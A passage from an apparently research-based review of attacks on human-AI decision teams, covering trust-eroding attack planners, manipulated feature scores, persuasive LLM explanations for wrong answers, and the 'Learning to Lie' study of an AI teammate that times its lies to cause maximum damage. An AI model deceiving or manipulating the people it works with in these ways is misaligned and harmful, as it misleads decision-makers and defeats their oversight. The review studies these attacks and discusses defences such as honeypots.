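Lu and colleagues trained the planner on 500 simulated people who each completed 20 tasks, half of them under attack. They compared it with four simpler strategies: never attacking, attacking at random half the time, attacking every high-confidence picture and attacking every picture. They tested each strategy on 50 simulated people and repeated the comparison five times.

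The researchers varied the cost of an attack from 0 to 0.3, and also tried a cost that grew by 5% with each attack. The planner did about as well as always attacking when the cost was low, and about as well as never attacking when it was very high. At costs in between, it beat all four alternatives.

One version of the simulated users followed a hidden Markov model that the researchers had fitted to the real participants' behaviour in the first 16 bird tasks. This gave the planner an advantage, because its own model of users had the same form. The other version used the two invented types. No real person faced the planner, so its success depends on how well these models describe people under a different pattern of attack.

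### Rejecting bad advice counts as a success

A more basic problem is that the utility function rewards the attacker every time the user rejects advice, even when the user is right to reject it because the attack has made it wrong.

The two invented user types have no memory. Their chance of accepting advice depends only on the current picture and whether the attacker has altered it, so an attack cannot make them rely less on the model in later tasks. The entire gain of 0.35 in the table comes from willing users correctly refusing a false answer. If the attacker earned utility only when users rejected unaltered advice, attacking these users would never increase that utility.

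The planner may even avoid the attacks that do the most harm. Suppose a willing user working alone is right on 95% of high-confidence pictures and 50% of low-confidence ones. Suppose also that the team's model is right 96% of the time when it isn't attacked and never when it is, and that whether the user accepts the model's answer doesn't otherwise depend on which of them is right.

| Picture | Team accuracy without attack | Team accuracy under attack | Loss |
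| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High confidence | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Low confidence | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Attacking the low-confidence picture does more than three times as much immediate damage, because the user accepts the false answer 60% of the time and often has no good answer of their own. The planner still does not attack it, because it receives no reward when the user accepts a false answer.

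This would be a sensible sacrifice if errors on easy pictures caused enough distrust later. That is possible for the simulated users fitted to real behaviour, because their trust states carry over. But the utility adds together rejections of good and bad advice, so a higher total doesn't show how much good advice the attacker has made people reject. A better test would count the correct recommendations that users rejected on unattacked tasks and compare that with the number they reject when nobody attacks.

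### Programs that steered real people

Earlier work provides evidence that a program can train on a model of people and then influence real people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first recorded how people behaved in simple games without an adversary. They trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to predict each person's next choice. They used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against this network because training it directly on people would have taken too many rounds. They then had the adversary play against new people.

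In the first game, a person repeatedly chose between two squares and received a small reward for some choices. The adversary had to make the person prefer one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. It succeeded by placing rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards mostly went unseen. Once the person had settled on the target, the adversary also made rewards there less frequent and saved the rest for later.

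In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary changed only the order of the symbols. The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to send back. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and another tried to make the two players' earnings equal.

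| Game | People used to train the network | New people tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target, against 50% for an even split |
| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Earned more than a random player or the fair adversary |
| Investment, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with a random player or the selfish adversary |

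In the first row, 70% is the average share of choices that went to the target square.

The adversary did somewhat better against the network than against people, reaching 76.4% rather than 70% in the first game. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can push people into situations missing from the training data, where the network's predictions may be poor. Lu's planner could have the same problem with real users.

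Adversaries were much less effective against a kind of learner they had not been trained on. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm achieved a bias of only 58.1% against the network trained on human choices, and an adversary trained on human choices achieved 55.2% against the algorithm.

None of these games included a decision-support system. The adversary controlled the rewards, the order of the symbols or the repayments, while an attacker in Lu's setting controls when an adviser makes mistakes. The investment game comes closest to an attack on trust, but its selfish adversary tried to win trust rather than destroy it. It began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The results make it more plausible that a planner could steer users, but they don't show that errors on easy tasks would drive users away from a good model.

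### Whether the attacker needs a model of the people

Later work suggests that an attacker does not always need a fitted model. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to compare psychological rules of thumb with mathematical models of choice. Competitors had to solve the same problem as in Dezfouli's first game, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side.

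Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe an entry that relied on people's liking for patterns. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. The program's two versions led 262 people to choose the target 69.8% of the time on average, almost exactly the same rate as Dezfouli's trained adversary achieved with different people. They beat every other entry, with a likely lead of two to eight percentage points over the best fixed schedule.

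The people paid for their loyalty. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) nevertheless concludes that choice engineering, which uses mathematical models, was the most successful method in its task. The papers may disagree because they compare different entries. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' winning programs reacted to each person's choices, whereas another part of the competition allowed only schedules fixed in advance. Either way, an attacker who can watch people's choices and respond to them may not need much data or a sophisticated model, at least in a task this simple.

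Some people also seem easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted a very small neural network to human behaviour in the two-squares and key-pressing games, then examined what an adversary changed in it. In the two-squares game, the adversary significantly changed the preferences the network settled into after unrewarded choices, but not after rewarded ones. A person's initial pattern also predicted how strongly the adversary could disrupt it (*r* = −0.60). George and colleagues propose watching for such changes as an early warning. An attacker could use the same information to identify the most susceptible people.

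*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) applies the two-squares and investment games to language models instead of people. Its results could matter for teams in which one AI system weighs another's advice, but they are not evidence about how human users lose trust.

### Catching errors that the attacker wants people to see

Lu's attacker must be able to alter the inputs, know the team's model in full, and see whether each user accepts its advice. They also need records of earlier users under attack to fit the trust model. An insider might have all this, but someone who can only submit an occasional image would not.

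The attack is also conspicuous, because users must see the model's errors to lose trust in it, and this gives the system's operator a chance to notice them too. A model that normally errs 4% of the time would make five or more errors in 16 independent tasks only about three times in 10,000. An operator who knew the right answers would therefore have good reason to investigate after a single session like those in the bird experiment.

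Lu and colleagues suggest two defences, neither of which they tested. Developers could make the model especially robust on cases that people find easy. Operators could also plant easy cases with known answers, called honeypots, and raise an alarm when the model gets one wrong. The honeypots would need to look like ordinary cases, or the attacker would learn to avoid them. If operators find an attack only after users have stopped relying on the model, they still have to persuade those users to rely on it again.

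## Explanations written to make wrong advice convincing

In an adversarial explanation attack, the attacker leaves the input and the recommendation unchanged and rewrites only the explanation, so that users keep trusting a wrong recommendation.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan, who also wrote *Position*, describe in *When AI Persuades* how an attacker could make wrong advice convincing. The attacker might plant instructions that make a language model argue more persuasively, tamper with its training data, or take over the software between the model and the screen. In one scenario, the attacker rewrites a financial assistant's explanations before they appear on a web page. Making the model robust to altered inputs would not help, because the attacker changes its output. Any procedure that shows people a model's reasons, including the explanation step of bi-directional adversarial explainability, is open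 to the same attack.

### When a more convincing explanation does harm

Convincing explanations of wrong advice can do damage only when the model is wrong, so the attack is limited against a good model. In the worked example from the first section, the person is right 70% of the time and follows 80% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. The table shows what happens when the attacker changes those acceptance rates, first with a model that is right 90% of the time and then with a model whose accuracy has fallen to 60% because of altered inputs.

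| Effect of the explanations | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Team accuracy, *m* = 0.9 | Team accuracy, *m* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack on explanations | 80% | 80% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Wrong advice looks better | 80% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| All advice looks better | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Wrong advice looks better, right advice looks worse | 20% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.46 |

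Even if the explanations persuade people to accept every wrong answer from the good model, the team's performance falls by only 1.4 percentage points. The drop is four times as large when the attacker has also corrupted the inputs.

The attacker also has to know which recommendations are wrong. Making every explanation of the good model more convincing raises the team's accuracy to 0.90, because people then follow a model that is more accurate than they are. The most harmful option is to also make the explanations of correct advice less convincing. This goes beyond the definition above, but researchers have tested an attack that does both.

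### Steering decisions with feature scores

Before language models wrote explanations in prose, most research on manipulated explanations concerned feature attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it pushed the model towards its answer. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for computing them.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) misled people into trusting a model by handcrafting explanations that hid sensitive features, as Li and Yin (2024) report in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Also in 2020, Slack and colleagues attacked the explanation methods themselves in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME and SHAP both probe a model with many altered copies of a case. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects these copies and discriminates only on real cases.

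Li and Yin replaced handcrafting with a search that needs no access to the team's model. It works like this:

1. Record how people decide when they see a case, a recommendation and an explanation. The researchers used 272 people and randomly distorted some of the explanations to see how people reacted.
2. Fit a small neural network *H* that predicts the person's decision from the case *x*, the recommendation *y*ₘ, the feature scores *e*, and the product of *x* and *e*. The product represents how a high score draws attention to a feature.
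3. Choose the decision that the attacker wants in each case.
4. Start from random scores and adjust them in small steps, so that *H* gives the wanted decision a higher probability. Stop when the prediction is close enough or after 100 steps.
5. Repeat the search five times and show people the average scores.

This resembles the gradient search for an adversarial input, except that the attacker runs it on their own model of the people. The sum of the new scores should also have the same sign as the recommendation, so that the explanation still appears to support it. Li and Yin enforce this with a penalty of either 0 or 1, which is flat almost everywhere and so gives the search no direction to move in. The finished scores matched the recommendations about as loosely as LIME's and less closely than SHAP's.

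The attacker aimed to make decisions unfair to a particular group. Each person judged 15 cases, and the recommendations were the same whichever explanation they saw. Between 65 and 92 people per task saw the manipulated scores, and others saw LIME or SHAP explanations.

| Task | Accuracy of the team's model | Accuracy of the attacker's model of people | Decisions the attacker wanted | Clearest effect |
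| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above $50,000 | 76% | 74% | Yes for men, no for women | Wider gap in false positives (*p* < 0.05) |
| Reoffending within two years | 62% | 79% | Yes for Black defendants, no for white ones | Wider gap in false positives (*p* < 0.05) |
| Biased text | 79% | 65% | Yes for Democratic-leaning text, no for Republican-leaning text | Wider gap in false negatives (*p* < 0.01) |
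| Toxic text | 86% | 76% | Yes if the target is white, no if Black | Marginally wider gap in false positives (*p* < 0.1) |

In the reoffending task, a false positive is a person whom the user expects to reoffend but who does not. The gap is the difference in false positive rates between Black and white defendants.

The attack therefore changed people's decisions as well as their opinions of the model. The size of the change is less clear, because the paper shows the sizes of the gaps only in a chart. The researchers tested two kinds of gap in each of the four tasks, and three of the eight gaps widened significantly at the usual 0.05 threshold. No task showed a significant effect on both kinds.

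The attacker's model of human behaviour may also be less impressive than its accuracy suggests. If people followed the recommendation 75% of the time, a rule that always predicted agreement would be 75% accurate too, and Li and Yin don't report such a baseline. But a crude model may be enough, since the attack worked in the biased-text task with a behaviour model that was only 65% accurate.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. Users rated the manipulated explanations about as highly as the others for transparency and usefulness. The exception was the toxicity task, where users trusted the model less with manipulated scores than with LIME (*p* < 0.01). But Li and Yin asked users only for ratings, not whether an explanation looked suspicious. Each user also saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with.

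The same method can help users. When Li and Yin chose target decisions by combining the model's answer with an independent human answer, the manipulated scores made people more accurate in three of the four tasks.

### Wrong answers with persuasive prose

Language models give an attacker much more freedom than a list of scores does. In *When AI Persuades*, 205 people recruited at a US university and on Mechanical Turk each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI answer and an explanation. The answer was wrong for 30 of the questions. For each question, people rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

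The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions widely used to test language models. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote the explanations. The researchers told it which answer to support and how to frame the argument along four dimensions:

| Dimension | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | What-if scenario, key features, analogy, step-by-step argument, stated uncertainty, reframing, or a plain statement |
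| Evidence | Citations and statistics, equations and proofs, or a general appeal to what the model has learned |
| Tone | Flattering, empathetic or neutral |
| Format | Visual emphasis or plain text |

Smaller language models checked that each explanation followed its instructions and estimated how convincing it was. The researchers then discarded the weakest ones. A real attacker could filter explanations the same way.

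One question was about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI chose "upward movement of the epiglottis", which is wrong because the epiglottis folds down. The explanation compared the epiglottis to a smart lid, praised the user's intuition and cited a well-known physiology textbook. Much of this is true or at least reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim that the epiglottis moves upward.

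### The trust miscalibration gap

The researchers measure the attack's success with the trust miscalibration gap. For a question *q* and a framing *s*, it is

Δ*T*(*q*, *s*) = E[*T*(*u*, *q*, *e*_A(*q*, *s*))] − E[*T*(*u*, *q*, *e*_B(*q*))],

where *T* is the trust rating, E is the average over users *u*, *e*_A is the attacker's explanation and *e*_B is the ordinary one. If users give a wrong answer 5.2 on average with the attacker's explanation and 4.6 with the ordinary one, the gap is +0.6. The attacker wants it to be as large as possible on questions that the model gets wrong.

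The experiment's ordinary trials paired a right answer with an explanation, and its adversarial trials paired a wrong answer with an explanation built from the same template. The recommendation therefore changed along with the explanation, although the attack is defined as leaving the recommendation unchanged. The difference between the two kinds of trial shows whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones when both come with similar arguments, but not how much trust the framing added. Measuring that would require comparing the same wrong answer with and without the framing.

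| Trials | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 4.43 | 4.81 | −0.38 |
| User relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| User relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| User relied on their view of AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.72 | 4.52 | +0.20 |

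The first row combines the paper's averages and trial counts. Across all trials, people trusted right answers only about 0.4 points more than wrong ones on a seven-point scale, which is poor discrimination given that the AI was wrong three times out of four.

The paper's main result is in the second row, which covers about 65% of trials. Among people who said they relied on the explanation, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.253). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so any advantage for right answers in this group was probably small, though a non-significant result doesn't by itself show that the two averages are equal.

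A more serious weakness is how people ended up in the group. They gave their reason after seeing the answer, so the answer could affect which reason they chose. Someone who knew an answer was wrong would tend to cite prior knowledge and drop out of the comparison. Those who remained were disproportionately people who had only the explanation to go on, and they unsurprisingly struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones.

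Prior knowledge helped, but not always. Even the people who relied on it rated wrong answers 4.47 on average, above the midpoint of the scale, presumably because some of them already believed something false.

### Where the explanations worked best

People were good at rejecting wrong answers to easy questions, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones (*p* = 0.009). They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology, medicine and health (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56). They trusted wrong answers much less than right ones in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98), in politics and history, and in social science and law. The medical result is worrying because decision-support systems are often used in medicine, though these participants were not clinicians.

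The researchers also conclude that educated users resist the attack better, but the difference in their figures seems to come mostly from greater trust in right answers. On average, people with a high-school diploma rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.37, and people with a master's degree rated it at 4.38. For right answers, the averages were 4.63 and 4.97.

Citations and statistics raised trust the most consistently of the framings. A neutral tone generally did better than flattery or empathy, especially in technical subjects. An attacker would therefore do better to imitate a dry expert report, which may be hard to tell from an honest one.

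The evidence for particular combinations of framings is much weaker. The paper's first version, from February 2026, ranks them by their gap. The gap ranges from +0.91, for a step-by-step argument with citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, to −3.51, for an analogy with equations. The four dimensions allow 126 combinations, so each has an average of about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right ones.

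Combinations with equations had even fewer ratings, because equations appeared only in mathematics and logic. That subject supplied 162 ratings of right answers, or at most about four for each of the 42 possible combinations with equations. The ten worst combinations all used equations, but so did five of the ten best. Averages over so few ratings would vary widely even if the framing made no difference.

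Trust fell by only about 0.2 points over the 40 questions. The researchers report that trust dropped to about 2 after people "detected" ten attacks in a row, but they counted any trust rating from 1 to 3 as a detection. People who give ten low ratings in a row will probably give another whether or not they have detected anything.

### From trust ratings to decisions

Nobody in this experiment had to make a decision, and the paper's sample question is about how much people trust the explanation rather than the answer. How much people trust advice can differ from how much they rely on it, so we can't tell from a rating of 4.5 how many people would have acted on the wrong answer.

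In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured people's decisions while keeping the AI's recommendation fixed. They asked 320 people to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o with no explanation, a neutral one, a persuasive one or an extremely persuasive one, depending on their group.

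The type of explanation affected how often people followed the prediction (*p* = 0.03), and explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong predictions. Accuracy didn't change significantly (*p* = 0.44). An attacker who could identify the wrong predictions and add persuasive explanations only to those would increase reliance on bad advice without increasing reliance on good advice. Exploratory results suggest that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

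Participants learned the correct answer after each case, which gave them a chance to become wary. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated a setting where users could not check the solution. Both the model's step-by-step reasoning and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct.

Feedback may matter more than the wording of an explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model over five conversations. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38%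 for the right one.

Many decision-support systems are closer to the second condition. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

### Stronger models and longer conversations

Llama-3.3-70B dates from late 2024, and newer models may argue better. The best evidence on their persuasiveness comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in text conversations about UK policy. They measured how much people's agreement with a policy changed, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

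The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 percentage points, while elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them raised their average to 9.7, but the improvement was not significant. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the neutral chat, talking to an AI increased donations by more than three times as much as talking to professional fundraisers did.

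Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, although other differences between the groups could explain part of that.

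Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied (*r* = 0.05). This fits the earlier finding that people who judge answers by their explanations have trouble recognising wrong answers.

These results don't transfer directly to decision support. Policy questions have no answer key, and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited members of the public rather than professionals judging cases in their own field. The explanations in *When AI Persuades* were also shorter, at 75 to 200 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and the restricted AI about 350. A stronger model may therefore gain little when the interface shows one short explanation, and considerably more when users can ask questions and argue back. No study has yet compared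 how well older and newer models defend the same wrong recommendations.

When Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decay would matter to a political campaign, but it would not protect a doctor or loan officer, who usually decides soon after reading the explanation.

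## An AI teammate that lies to its team

A hostile AI teammate takes part in the task, so it can give a wrong answer when that will do the most harm. It does not have to alter a scan or rewrite an explanation. Each lie looks like an ordinary mistake to the people on the team.

The main evidence comes from the trivia experiment in *Learning to Lie*. Musaffar and colleagues had 75 university students play in person in 25 teams of three, each with one AI assistant. The students knew they had to judge the assistant for themselves, but not that it would start working against them.

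### The game

Each team played 25 rounds, and each round had four steps:

1. The players chose an easy, medium or hard question.
2. Each player answered alone and rated their confidence.
3. The assistant's answer appeared. The players discussed the question in a text chat, and each divided their influence points.
4. The players learned the correct answer and their score.

In the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In each of the last 15, a program chose whether the assistant would tell the truth or lie. The program already had the correct answer and each player's own answer.

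A sample discussion in the paper, from round 4, when the assistant was still honest, shows how its answer could sway the players. Two players had answered Berkshire, while the third player and the assistant had answered Hertfordshire. One of the Berkshire players then guessed Hertfordshire and said this was only because the AI had chosen it, and the other began to lean the same way.

### What one lie costs

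A team's score is the total weight its three players give to correct members, up to 3. Suppose each player gives every member, including the assistant, a weight of 0.25, and two of the players are right. If the assistant is also right, each player has placed 0.75 on correct members, and the team scores 2.25. If the assistant lies, the team scores 1.5.

If the players have become wary and give the assistant a weight of 0.1 and each player 0.3, the truth earns the team 2.1 points and a lie earns it 1.8. With fixed weights, the immediate loss from a lie is always the total weight that the three people give the assistant, which here is only 0.3.

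A lie can also change the weights in the same round. When the attacker decides to lie, the assistant gives the same answer as the player who has been most accurate so far, provided that answer is wrong. In the example with equal weights, the players would see two members on each side, with the AI agreeing with the team's best player. If this persuaded each person to move another 0.1 of weight from the correct players to the best player, the score would fall from 1.5 to 1.2.

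The players gave the assistant fewer points on easy questions than on hard ones. A lie on a hard question therefore does the team more immediate harm, and the players probably also forgive it more easily. Lu's attacker, whose goal was to make users notice the errors, favored easy questions.

A lie can lower the score without changing the team's decision, because a real team usually has to choose one answer, which might be the one with the most weight behind it. If the assistant has a weight of 0.1 and each player has 0.3, two correct players outweigh the third player and the lying assistant by 0.6 to 0.4, so the team still chooses correctly. With equal weights, the same lie produces a tie, and a little persuasion would be enough to make the team choose wrongly.

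### Two models of how people give influence

A lie may reduce the assistant's later influence. The attacker weighs this risk using its learned model of how people assign weights. Lu's hidden Markov model inferred trust, whereas these players stated their weights in every round. Musaffar's team built two versions of the attacker's model.

One comes from psychology. It extends a 2021 model by Y. Guo and X. J. Yang of one person's trust in one robot. If a member has been right *n*ₛ times and wrong *n*_f times, a person's trust in that member follows the distribution

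Beta(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ, 1 + *w*_f*n*_f).

A Beta distribution describes how likely each value between 0 and 1 is, and Beta(*a*, *b*) has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The numbers *w*ₛ and *w*_f set how strongly the person reacts to successes and failures. If *w*ₛ = 1 and *w*_f = 2, a failure counts twice as much as a success:

| Assistant's record | Distribution | Expected trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
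| 7 right, 3 wrong | Beta(8, 7) | 0.53 |
| 8 right, 3 wrong | Beta(9, 7) | 0.56 |
| 7 right, 4 wrong | Beta(8, 9) | 0.47 |

In the first row's record, a lie lowers trust in the assistant by about 0.06 and a true answer raises it by about 0.03. After one lie, the assistant would need three correct answers in a row to bring trust above its earlier level.

Musaffar and colleagues allowed people to have different sensitivities to humans and to the AI. They scaled each person's trust values to sum to 1 and used them as weights. If a player's expected trust is 0.53 in the assistant and 0.45 in each of the three players, including themselves, the assistant's weight is 0.53/(0.53 + 3 × 0.45), or about 0.28. One more lie lowers this weight to about 0.26. The attacker estimated the sensitivities after round 10, from how the team had behaved with an honest assistant.

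This model gives past events the same weight however long ago they happened, and it ignores their order. Five recent errors count the same as five errors at the start, although people usually pay more attention to recent events.

The other model is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 16 units each. It predicts the whole table of weights from the round number, each member's record over the previous five rounds, and who is right in the current round. The researchers chose five rounds both to imitate limited human memory and to save computing time. Using more or fewer rounds made little difference to the network's accuracy.

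The network has an advantage over the Beta model because it uses information about the current round. Musaffar and colleagues treat a correct answer as a rough sign of confidence. A player who knows the answer will probably argue for it more firmly and gain influence during the discussion. The Beta model relies on running totals, so it cannot predict this shift.

The researchers compared the models by repeatedly holding back one team and predicting its behaviour from the others. The network was the most accurate. The Beta model predicted the team's total score slightly better than assuming that everyone always gives equal weights, but it predicted the individual weights worse than that assumption did. An attacker using the Beta model therefore based its plans on a rather poor description of its teammates.

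The paper changed before it appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Musaffar and colleagues now describe the psychological model as not far behind the network. A third-party summary of the paper by Musaffar and colleagues gives a new formula for it. For a member who has been right *n* times in *k* rounds,

trust = (*α* + *n*)/(*β* + *n*) + *w*_f(*k* − *n*).

Here *α*/*β* is the trust a member starts with, and *w*_f must be negative for failures to reduce trust. Each failure lowers trust by the same amount, however long the member's record is. In the Beta model, a long honest record makes each new failure less damaging, so an attacker could benefit more from waiting.

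### How the attacker decides when to lie

The attacker compares possible sequences of truths and lies and picks the one it expects to do the most damage. It uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last round, so it doesn't calculate the same situation twice. It plans to the end of the game when it uses the Beta model, but only five rounds ahead when it uses the network, because a longer search with the network would take too much computation.

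Two rules simplify the search. The assistant answers correctly when all three players are right and incorrectly when all three are wrong. The second rule also helps hide the attack, because a wrong answer hardly stands out when every player is wrong too.

With the network, the attacker tries to make the team's total score as low as possible. With the Beta model, it tries to maximise the team's score without the assistant minus its score with the assistant. In the example with equal weights and two correct players, the team would score 2 without the assistant. A lie lowers that to 1.5, a gain of 0.5 for the attacker, and the truth raises it to 2.25, a loss of 0.25.

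The same plan is best for both goals if the predictions are the same. In the Beta model, the weight people give one another depends only on the players' own records, so the assistant cannot change the score they would get without it.

Under the Beta model, the most damaging plan may be simply to lie every time. In the example above, the assistant has been right seven times and wrong three times, and trust in each player is 0.45. If two of the three players are right in each of the last 15 rounds and the other numbers stay the same, the team would score 30 points over those rounds without the assistant. An assistant that lies every time lowers this by about 5.4 points. One that tells the truth once and then lies 14 times lowers it by only about 5.2, because the trust it gains adds less damage than the skipped lie would have done. No other mixture of truths and lies lowers the score more than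 lying every time.

With these invented numbers, the attacker does best without planning ahead, though other sensitivities could make patience more worthwhile. But Musaffar and colleagues added a term to this attacker's goal, based on its ratio of right to wrong answers, to make up for the Beta model's performance. Perhaps the model on its own recommended lying too often.

### What happened to the teams

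Thirteen teams faced the attacker that used the neural network, and their average score per round was significantly lower in the last 15 rounds than in the first ten (*p* < 0.01). The other 12 teams faced the attacker that used the Beta model. Their scores also fell, but not significantly (*p* = 0.12). The neural network attacker did significantly more harm than the Beta model attacker (*p* < 0.05).

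According to the summary of the 2026 version, the two falls were 24% and 15%. A 15% fall would matter in practice, and 12 teams are too few to conclude that the Beta-model attack was harmless.

Players learned to distrust the assistant. With the network attacker, the points they put on the assistant's answer fell clearly as the game went on (*p* < 0.001). But the points they put on the best and worst players' answers showed only weak trends, so teams did not learn which human teammates to trust instead.

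Musaffar and colleagues offer several explanations. The players may have been too similar in ability to tell apart, or people may be slow to revise their opinion of other people. The attack may also have contributed, because the assistant lied by agreeing with the best player when that player was wrong, and some of the distrust of the AI could have spread to the player.

These trends are a little hard to interpret because the points counted for the assistant's answer include those given to any player who chose the same answer. A falling line could mean that people trusted the assistant less, that it agreed with less popular players, or both.

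The setting was unusually favourable to the people because they learned after every question whether the assistant had been right. They still lost a significant number of points before they adjusted. A hospital team might wait weeks for the same information. But professionals who know one another's strengths might shift their trust to the right colleague faster than students who had just started playing together.

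The attacker also benefited from the feedback. Both of its models predict influence from records of who was right, and they work only if the people see those records too. Musaffar and colleagues consider the attack largely ineffective in real situations because outcomes there are often delayed or ambiguous. That seems right for this program, but a cruder attack would not need the records.

### Whether the planning did the harm

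The attack controlled when the assistant made errors and also made it wrong more often. A fair test of whether the timing mattered would compare this assistant with one that is wrong equally often but in random rounds. The 2025 paper has no such comparison group, and the summary of the 2026 version doesn't mention one.

The missing group matters because the honest assistant was much better at trivia than the players. The paper gives accuracy by difficulty for 375 questions, equivalent to 15 full games. The figures, which appear to be for the players alone, average 42% in the first ten rounds and 45% in the last 15. The mix of difficulties barely changed, so harder questions do not explain the lower scores.

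A rough calculation shows how much of the damage could come from accuracy alone. Suppose the players are right 44% of the time throughout and give every member equal weight:

| The assistant | Expected score per round | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is right 75% of the time | 1.55 | |
| Gets no weight from anyone | 1.32 | −15% |
| Guesses among four options | 1.18 | −24% |
| Is always wrong | 0.99 | −36% |

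A team that recognized at once that the assistant was lying and ignored it would still lose 15%, because it would be without its best member. With an assistant that merely guessed, the team would lose 24%. These losses equal the two reported falls, but the exact match is a coincidence, because real players did not weight members equally and gave the assistant less weight as it failed. The calculation does show that falls of this size can happen without clever timing.

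The researchers do not report how often the assistant was right during the attack. If the players' errors are independent, all three are right in about 9% of rounds and all three are wrong in about 18%. In the rest, the attacker can choose a right or wrong answer, so under the rules the assistant's accuracy could be anywhere from about 9% to 82%.

The network attacker may have been more effective just because it lied more often, rather than because it had a better model of people. Trust in the assistant also fell more steeply under that attack, as frequent lying would cause. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could report how often each attacker lied, or show new teams the same number of errors as each attacker made, in a random order.

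The experiment does show that three people who talked to one another and saw the assistant's record after every round did not stop it from lowering their score. This finding is useful even if the neural network added nothing.

### Language models in the players' place

Musaffar and colleagues also gave the players' task to four language models: GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received the answers, the chat and the record of who had been right in earlier rounds, then divided 100 points among the three players and the assistant. The researchers left out the trivia questions because the models had probably seen the answers in training.

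Every model scored significantly lower in the attacked rounds (*p* < 0.05 for GPT-4o mini and *p* < 0.01 for the others), even though the models, unlike the students, had been warned in the prompt that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams, and the other three did slightly worse.

The largest drops in score came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as the reasoning continues. They also point out that these two models had the highest scores before the attack, so their scores had more room to fall. If a model correctly relies heavily on a good assistant, its score will drop further when that assistant starts lying.

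GPT-4o mini scored noticeably higher with the chat than without it, while cutting the record to the last three rounds made little difference. The way people discuss a question seems to contain clues about who is right that their past results do not. The attacker's models did not use the chat, so a more capable attacker could probably exploit it too.

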